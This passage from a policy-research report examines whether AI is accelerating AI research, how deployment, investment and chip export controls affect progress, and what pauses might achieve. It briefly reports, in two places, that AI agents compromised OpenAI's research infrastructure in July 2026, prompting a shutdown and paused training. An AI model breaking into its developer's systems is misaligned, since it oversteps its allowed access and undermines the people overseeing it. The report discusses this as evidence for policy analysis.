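Work that only people can do may be a second bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that all have to be done. It distinguishes gains in efficiency, which get more work out of each chip on tasks AI can already do, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. With efficiency gains alone, the remaining human tasks would limit the pace of research, so a lasting acceleration requires AI to keep taking over more of them. The paper leaves aside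 shortages of experiment compute, so it addresses only half of the objection.

### Coding, judgement and experiments

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, deals with both bottlenecks by dividing research labour into coding and research taste. Coding turns ideas into experiments. Research taste means deciding which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. Faster coding lets a developer run more experiments until chips run short. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it remains useful when chips are scarce.

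The model uses the same formulas throughout, but different parts of them matter at different times. At first, the main question is when AI could replace a developer's entire coding staff. To estimate this, the model adjusts METR's time-horizon trend for slower growth in compute and labour, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that later doublings are easier. Once AI can do all the coding, the pace depends on how soon it matches the research taste of the best human researchers. That depends on how much automated coding speeds up research and how good AI's taste already is by then.

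After that point, human researchers are no longer needed. If taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even with no further gain in coding and no extra chips. This is close to Forethought's condition that r exceeds 1, but it is based on estimates of AI's judgement, whereas Forethought's is based on past trends in efficiency. If taste improves too slowly, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more compute. With one contributor's settings, the model gives a 26 per cent chance that AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work would follow within a year of fully automated coding.

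The model's makers acknowledge that many of its settings are intuitive guesses. This version predicted fully automated coding three to five years later than their previous model did, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. METR's findings at Anthropic the following autumn count against that change.

### Inside Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describe the evidence METR had. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, internal measures of training, and figures on training compute and staffing. METR also saw staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

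Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace. The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's main estimate from this index is a 1.9-fold increase, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave increases of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fitted about equally well. Including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may exaggerate the change.

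Anthropic's newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in its pace more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that the company made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It estimated that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up in October 2026, but thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the company's speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff said on average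 that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR had the right to disclose where a removal affected its findings. Anthropic said the details it removed could speed up other AI developers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. Mowshowitz says it includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

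Anthropic's estimate was similar. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

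### How much labour does a doubling take?

If AI doubled the overall pace, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, made a rough calculation. Progress comes from training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half, and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better methods depend on labour and experiment compute. If these have equal weight, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that doubling the pace would initially take four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by October 2026 it might take about ten times.

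Other estimates start from programmers' output. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that engineers working 1.6 times as fast would speed up AI progress by only 15 to 20 per cent, because engineering is one part of research labour and labour is one of several inputs. By the second quarter, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that researchers' total output must have more than doubled, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

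### A trend that changes its own slope

A time trend fitted to Anthropic's index up to October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed. A steeper line or a curve could fit the later data, but it would only describe the change after it had happened. Progress driven by AI systems doing research resembles a time trend in that it can continue without new spending. But it depends on how capable AI has become and on whether developers use it for research. If they stopped that research for a year, the improvements it would have produced would not happen just because a year had passed.

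The finding also makes it harder for Whitfill and colleagues to justify leaving labour out of their main model. The omission mattered little while compute was growing much faster than staff. But if AI multiplied research labour by ten in a year while compute quadrupled, total research input in their variant that includes labour would grow more than sevenfold, compared with a little over twofold before. Labour would account for over three-quarters of that growth, measured in logarithms.

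Compute still matters on these figures. Cotra's tenfold increase in labour made methods improve only two or three times as fast, so a shortage of chips, or something else, was greatly limiting the benefit. But the shortage cannot be as severe as in the formula where research never more than doubles, unless METR has greatly overestimated AI's contribution.

Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period METR studied, so the assessment does not show whether AI researchers could have kept up the faster pace with a fixed supply of chips. A temporary spurt and a self-sustaining acceleration would also look much the same in their first year. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how much each further increase in research labour adds to progress, and Anthropic has kept most of the relevant figures private.

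## Does deployment make the next AI better, and would limiting it cause delay?

Deployment can help a developer build its next AI model by bringing in money, feedback and experience of running AI cheaply. But one more customer does not automatically teach the developer anything, whereas aircraft workers get practice from every aeroplane they build. This is because an AI model stays the same however many people use it. Developers can also use a model in their own research, which requires no customers.

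### Customers' money and investors' money

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion a year later and $105 billion in August 2026. It describes a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI.

Customers have paid for only part of that compute. OpenAI earned about $13 billion in 2025, and TechSpot reports that it spent $7.5 billion on serving customers and $19.2 billion on research and development. The remaining $5.5 billion or so could have paid for less than a third of the research, so investors had to cover most of it. More than half of the research money went to Microsoft, probably for training models, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*.

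Anthropic's customers contributed much more in 2026. In the first half of the year, the company earned $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

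Losing this revenue would not stop Anthropic's research at once. The company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and its savings would cover nearly six years at that rate. But Anthropic plans to spend much more on compute. Its commitments total at least $542 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and Tully estimates that it cannot cancel about $441 billion of its contracts. It will need far more customers or investment to pay for them.

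Investors, in turn, are counting on future customers. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculates that a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic requires yearly revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited by Sacra. A ban on releasing new models might have little effect on funding if everyone expected it to last six months, but a permanent ban could frighten investors away long before the companies ran out of cash.

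Investors sometimes fund AI companies before they have sales. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion in 2025 without having released a product.

### What developers learn from users

Developers also train models on data from their users. In May 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it had used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal for an update to GPT-4o. The ratings helped make the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it. Later that year Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their conversations.

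The makers of Cursor, a programming tool, have published a rare measurement of how much deployment can improve a model. In September 2025 they described retraining their code-suggestion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

That is a real gain on one narrow task, but no leading developer has published an estimate of how much user data adds to general ability. The GPT-4o episode shows that ratings can reward answers people like instead of correct ones. Computers can check some answers without customers' help, so user feedback may matter more for work that requires judgement.

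### Does the cost of running AI follow an experience curve?

Serving customers also gives engineers practice at running models cheaply. Google's chief executive said on its *Q4 earnings call* that the company cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78 per cent over 2025 through better models, greater efficiency and fuller use of its chips. Forlini describes how Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each job to one of its suppliers' chips. Such savings can help with the next model too, because reinforcement learning and AI-assisted research both require running models many times.

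The cost of running AI might therefore follow an experience curve, with cumulative output measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that token processing has been growing about tenfold a year, at Google and across all providers. If the cumulative total has grown at the same rate, it has doubled about 3.3 times a year. Google's 78 per cent saving then corresponds to a learning rate of 37 per cent.

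In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on three benchmarks fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated this cost by multiplying the tokens that models used by the cheapest available price per token. To estimate how much of the fall came from better methods, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep the price of those close to the cost of running them. After they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the remaining fall was about threefold a year.

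| Measure | Yearly fall | Learning rate if cumulative tokens grow tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cost of serving Gemini | 4.5-fold | 37% |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | 38–50% |
| The same for downloadable models, after removing hardware savings | About 3-fold | 28% |

These learning rates are only illustrative, because the periods do not match exactly and the tokens come from many different models. Cost and output have also both changed at a fairly steady rate, so by Sahal's identity a time trend would fit equally well. The threefold figure is uncertain too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a 90 per cent interval of 1.5- to 6.8-fold for one of the benchmarks, and warns that the estimate rests on a small group of models over a short time.

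Prices are also a poor guide to costs. OpenAI cut the price of two recent models after business customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese ones, according to TNW's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the clearest break in token prices came in May 2024, when competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek began to intensify. DeepSeek later charged $0.55 per million input tokens for its reasoning model R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du attributes the gap to OpenAI's market power, arguing that DeepSeek could hardly have charged so little if reasoning were inherently expensive. Among the most expensive models, time explains only 3 per cent of the variation in price.

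Even a steady fall in cost would not show that serving customers had caused it. Through research, a developer can train a smaller model that matches last year's large one and is cheaper to serve from the first day. Lower prices also increase use, so falling costs may be causing output to grow, as Nordhaus warned about other technologies.

Tokens are also an awkward measure of experience. A reasoning model may use thousands of tokens on a question that an older model answered in a sentence. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that Google's totals mostly measure computing effort. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell.

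A proper test would need data on the cost of serving models of constant quality and the number of tokens served, over a period when that number did not grow steadily. Google's monthly token total has grown unevenly enough for such a test. It more than doubled between May and June 2025, then took until about October to grow by another third. But Google has not published unit costs for those months, and other public data are mainly price lists, occasional totals and outside estimates. An experience curve for serving AI is plausible, since engineers do learn from running large systems, but nobody outside the companies can yet measure how much they learn.

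### Models at work inside the laboratory

The fastest-growing channel is the use of AI in developers' own research, which does not depend on the public. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Across the research organisation, AI agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the researchers' spending on coding agents, measured at those prices, has been doubling roughly every month.

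These figures measure use rather than progress. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's researchers were each running a record number of experiments, but the company's compute had also grown a lot.

Spending per researcher rose especially fast in late July. The programmer Willison (2026) guesses that this was when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the model was helping with research before any customer could use it. METR guesses that AI's help produced most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, which also suggests that internal use matters more than user feedback or practice at serving customers.

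### What different limits would change

A ban on public release could free a lot of chips for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. If a complete ban had let it move every chip to research, its research compute would have roughly doubled. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, so it could have increased its research compute by about two-thirds, assuming chips for both uses cost the same.

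This gain might outweigh the lost revenue for some time. Suppose a developer's research compute normally quadruples every year. A ban doubles it immediately, but because of the lost revenue, it then only doubles each year.

| Time since the ban | Research compute without a ban | Research compute with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 |
| 1 year | 4 | 4 |
| 2 years | 16 | 8 |
| 3 years | 64 | 16 |

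In this example, the ban gives the developer more research compute for the first year. After three years, the developer has a quarter of the compute it would have had without the ban, which puts it one year behind in compute. Its methods might lag less, because the extra early experiments would have helped improve them. The developer would be worse off if it could no longer afford its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so a sharp loss of funding could force them to give up the capacity that the ban had freed.

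A ban on one company would also help its rivals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. Revenue and funding let OpenAI take a larger share of the chips. If it stopped buying, other companies could use many of those chips, and the world would lose less progress than OpenAI would.

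Limits on particular uses would usually have less effect on development. A rule against helping people break into computers, for instance, might not cost a developer much revenue or stop it from learning from other customers. A ban on coding agents would have more effect, because You and Bye credit those agents with much of the surge in revenue in 2026. Even then, the developer's own programmers could keep using them unless the ban covered internal use.

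A limit that did cover internal use would slow research directly. If METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, taking AI away from its researchers would slow progress from 1.9 to about 1.2 times its pace before the speed-up. Such a limit would be hard to enforce, because a regulator can easily see whether a product is on sale but not whether a programmer is using an unreleased model.

### What happened when companies held models back

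Early release delays show little sign of having slowed development. OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 from February to November 2019 because it feared misuse, and released smaller versions in the meantime. In May 2020 it introduced GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. But GPT-2 was not a commercial product, so holding it back cost OpenAI no significant revenue.

National restrictions have cut developers off from customers, but only in some places and for limited periods. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in 2023. In June 2024 Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public posts, after regulators objected, and postponed its AI assistant in Europe until the following March. It still released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Nobody has measured how quickly these companies would have progressed without the restrictions,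 and a small delay could easily have gone unnoticed. These cases also don't show what would happen if a developer lost all its customers for years.

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 are more informative because they applied inside the company. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while staff adapted to the new rules.

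On 7 August OpenAI imposed further security restrictions on Astra alone, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent. But the allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the reduction. These figures imply that the total allocation fell by only about 2 per cent.

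Researchers had evidently found other uses for most of the chips. This is good evidence that restricting one model need not leave compute idle, though it covers only one week at one company. OpenAI did not measure how much the switch slowed its research. Work on a weaker model may be less useful, and data on how chips were allocated would not show this.

### Less exposure without slower progress

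Deployment limits can reduce harm even if they do not slow development. A model that can find flaws in software is less dangerous when only a few security teams have it than when anyone can buy access. Limiting access to those teams for six months gives them time to repair some of the flaws before the model is released more widely. The developer might spend the same six months building a more capable model, in which case the limit would reduce the harm from the first model without delaying the next one.

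How long this protection lasts depends on other developers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that the leading models' abilities are likely to become widely available without restrictions in less than a year. A single company that withholds a model can therefore probably delay public access to its abilities by months. A longer delay would require limits on its rivals too, including those that let anyone download their models.

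A ban on public release also offers little protection against what a model does before release. The agents that compromised OpenAI's infrastructure in July were already running inside the company.

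## Would restricting investment or chips slow AI?

Money improves an AI model only after a developer has spent it on chips, data centres, experiments and a training run. The largest purchases take the longest, so a limit on investment might not affect new models for a year or more. Lifting the limit would not bring an immediate recovery either.

### From money to a model

Edelman and Ho (2025), writing for Epoch AI, estimated these lead times. The lead times depend on how much a developer wants to spend, because spending more requires building things that nobody has built yet.

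| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Major upgrades to chip factories | About 2 years |
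| About $300 billion | New chip factories | 4–5 years |

Once the chips are running, the developer still needs time for experiments and perhaps three months for a final training run.

Spending has reached the lower half of this table. The five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own most of the world's AI chips) spent $156 billion on capital investments in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion for 2027. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

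If investors stopped funding new projects today, existing chips would keep running, and already funded data centres could keep opening for a year or two. A rule that also stopped developers from renting existing chips would have an effect much sooner.

### Why growth might slow without a law

Edelman and Ho argue that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute even if no government restricts it. Nobody knows what a computer a thousand times larger would earn, so investors prefer to pay for one stage, see what its products earn, and then decide on the next. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Larger stages take longer to build, so investors wait longer to see what each one earns.

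Going from $30 million to $300 billion is four tenfold increases, and the lead time rises from almost nothing to four or five years, so each tenfold increase adds roughly a year.

In mid-2025 OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030. Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. The delay is this long, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, because the delays from each round of investment add up. Suppose each round multiplies compute by 2.2, and the first takes a year. Each later round then takes about four months longer than the one before. Reaching a trillion dollars takes a little over five rounds, which would last about nine years instead of five.

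The result depends heavily on the extra lead time for each tenfold increase. Edelman and Ho also mention eight months, and consider four months plausible. With four months, the same calculation gives about 2032. They note that xAI built its Colossus data centre in only 122 days and that governments could pay to speed up construction. Their forecast also concerns a developer's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of it.

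### The forecast after a year

Developers' spending on compute has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that it is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Timelines for data centre sites still range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). But xAI planned to bring its second Colossus site to one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear power plant, in 12 months, Quartz (2026) reports.

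The world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown more slowly than the leading developers' spending. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This only weakly supports Edelman and Ho, because 2023 was an exceptional year after the release of ChatGPT, and any slowing since then is not statistically significant.

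A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the developer rents what others have built. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so frontier developers still have plenty to take over. Anthropic, for example, now uses the first Colossus site, which was already built. Lead times therefore limit the world's compute before they limit any one developer's.

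Spending on compute cannot keep growing at current rates for long. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, and at fourfold annual growth it would spend $640 billion a year by late 2028, most of what all five hyperscalers are due to invest in 2026. Edelman and Ho expected a slowdown "soon", which was too early, but their argument remains untested for the largest projects in their table.

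Shortages of particular parts also limit what money can buy. In 2025 the supply of AI chips depended mainly on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a developer with more cash could not simply order more processors. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists financing, equipment and local opposition as risks to OpenAI's $500 billion building programme. Lordstown, where one of the sites is under way, has banned future data centres.

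### American chip controls on China

The United States' attempt to keep the best chips out of China is the closest thing to a natural experiment on restricting them. The rules have changed several times, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describe.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips |
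| October 2023 | It tightens the rules and covers more chips |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, but China then limits imports of the chip |
| November 2026 | It restricts chips for overseas data centres that Chinese companies use |

Nvidia later prepared to sell China the more powerful H200, but a company that obeyed both American and Chinese rules would have little use for it. Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* that American regulators require buyers to use the chips inside China, while the Chinese government has told companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations.

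Many chips reached China anyway. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute, so smuggling added roughly half as much compute as the country had legally. The rules also generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. In early 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule limiting worldwide access to AI chips. AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips then went to data centres that Chinese companies used.

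The new US rule on AI chip access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, unless they are going to American companies' own data centres.

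### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The gap between individual developers can be larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

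The gap in ability is much smaller. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In skills relevant to cybersecurity, the lag in October was six to seven months.

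Other measures show the performance gap between US and Chinese AI narrowing sharply. Stanford's AI Index puts it at 2.7 per cent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, compared with an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. But differences in test scores shrink when both sides get close to full marks.

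Trailing models can be fewer months behind the leaders without being any closer in ability, because the lag in months depends on how fast the leaders are improving. The four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026 corresponded to 8 points on the ECI. Before April 2024, the leading models needed a year to gain that much.

Public models may also understate the American lead. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI says the gap may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

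### What lag should the compute gap produce?

The models from earlier sections give a rough answer. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, and compute grows fourfold a year for both. The follower then has the compute that the leader had 20 months earlier. If it also has to discover all its own methods, those are 20 months behind too, according to the research-effort model of Whitfill and colleagues. Its AI models would therefore also be 20 months behind.

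Now suppose the follower learns each new method as soon as the leader does and falls behind only because its training runs are smaller. If methods become 3.5 times as efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, effective compute grows 14-fold a year, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 10 months behind.

| Follower's compute | Lag if it finds its own methods | Lag if it shares the leader's methods |
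|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 14 months | 7 months |
| One-seventh | 17 months | 9 months |
| One-tenth | 20 months | 10 months |

The average measured lag of seven months is much closer to the last column. Chinese developers therefore seem either to learn a great deal from others or to use their compute unusually well. The match is only approximate, since benchmark scores may overstate some models' abilities and progress has sped up since the period these growth rates cover.

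A steady lag also does not mean the controls failed. In both columns, a follower whose compute stays at the same fraction of the leader's stays the same number of months behind. The controls would have to slow the growth of Chinese compute to make the lag grow, and Epoch AI guesses that the overall ratio had not changed much by April 2026.

### Efficiency or copying?

A chip shortage gives developers a reason to find ways to use fewer chips. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A company with small training runs can also take more risks, because it loses less when a run fails.

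Epoch AI doubts that this gives Chinese developers an advantage overall. Testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI and Google, which have plenty, produced the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. DeepSeek published GRPO, so American companies could use it too, and an invention that makes both sides twice as efficient doesn't change the ratio between them.

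Copying helps followers more than the leader, because they can skip the failed experiments the leader has already run. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, sometims with several times less compute. Distillation is a more direct form of copying, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with only about 4 billion tokens.

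Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes training several times more efficient, which is not enough to close a tenfold gap. The benefits of distillation also shrink in small models. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. A developer also needs its own reinforcement learning to build broad reasoning skills.

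Distillation also complicates the compute figures because, as Epoch AI points out, the usual counts leave out the compute used for the original model. A Chinese model trained on Claude's answers benefits from American chips that estimates of Chinese compute don't include.

Anthropic combines these explanations in a paper on AI leadership, which argues that limited compute holds Chinese developers back and that they have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in the export controls. The company would benefit from tighter rules on its rivals, but the figures above are consistent with its account.

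### What the controls cannot show

The lag might have little to do with compute. Even a follower with unlimited chips would need time to work out what the leader had done and then train a model. A small academic team took seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A seven-month lag could therefore be due entirely to the time it takes to copy the leader's work.

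There is also no good comparison from before the controls, because they began in October 2022 and ECI scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The supply of chips did not clearly drop on any one date either. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, so those that had stocked up could keep working through the three months it lasted.

Chinese developers also have less money. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for them. It also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together, these figures imply that Chinese companies got about 6.4 times less compute, which is a lag of 16 months if compute grows fourfold a year. Without the controls, the same spending would have left a fourfold gap, or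 a lag of 12 months. By this calculation, the controls added only about four months. They could have added more, since some companies may have spent less because they could not buy the chips they wanted.

Lower spending in China may partly be a choice. In testimony to the House select committee on China, Chan said that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI to improve other industries and services, rather than to reach artificial general intelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) similarly describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment.

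The November 2026 rule could be a better test if it sharply reduces the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. But Ahmed reports a simultaneous crackdown on distillation, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

### One country is not the world

China's experience probably understates the effect of a worldwide compute cap, because Chinese developers kept access to research papers, people and AI models from countries whose compute was still growing quickly. If every developer faced the same shortage, nobody would be far enough ahead to copy. The middle column of the last table would then be the better guide, and the same proportional cut would cause a delay about twice as long.

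Restricting only the leading companies would also slow their followers, who would have less to learn from. But some researchers might take their knowledge to unrestricted companies. Some have already moved from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral.

Followers may learn less from the leaders even without new restrictions. If AI systems do more of the research and leading companies keep their best systems private, followers cannot distil those systems or use them in their own work. Epoch AI expects this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

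### Money, chips and researchers

A cap on outside investment would hurt a company that relies on investors much more than one that can pay for research from its revenue, while a cap on total spending would affect both. Compute already accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, so a company under a cap could not free up much money for chips by cutting salaries.

Companies without legal access to chips can buy smuggled ones, which sell for up to twice what the manufacturer charges. DeepSeek plans to use Huawei chips in a data centre of roughly one gigawatt, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. But Huawei cannot get enough advanced memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only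 about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Relaxing a chip limit can increase a country's computing power much faster than building factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

Whether researchers can replace chips depends on the formula used for research output. If human researchers have the two-thirds weight that Whitfill and colleagues gave them, a developer that lost half of its experiment compute could maintain its research with 41 per cent more staff. If labour and compute are instead of little use without each other, a developer that started with a balance of the two could not make up for the loss with any number of researchers. Hiring also does not directly replace the compute used in training runs. To offset a training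 run of half the size, researchers would have to make methods twice as efficient, which normally takes about seven months.

There is no comparable experiment with limits on research staff. Such limits would probably have slowed AI considerably a few years ago, when people did all the research. Developers can now give some of that work to AI agents, which run on chips, so a developer that could not hire could buy more chips and run more agents. Limits on chips would reduce both the agents and the experiments it could run.

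## How long would a pause or compute cap delay dangerous capabilities?

A two-year pause would not necessarily delay AI by two years. The delay depends on which activities stop, how much progress depends on them, and what developers can do when the restriction ends.

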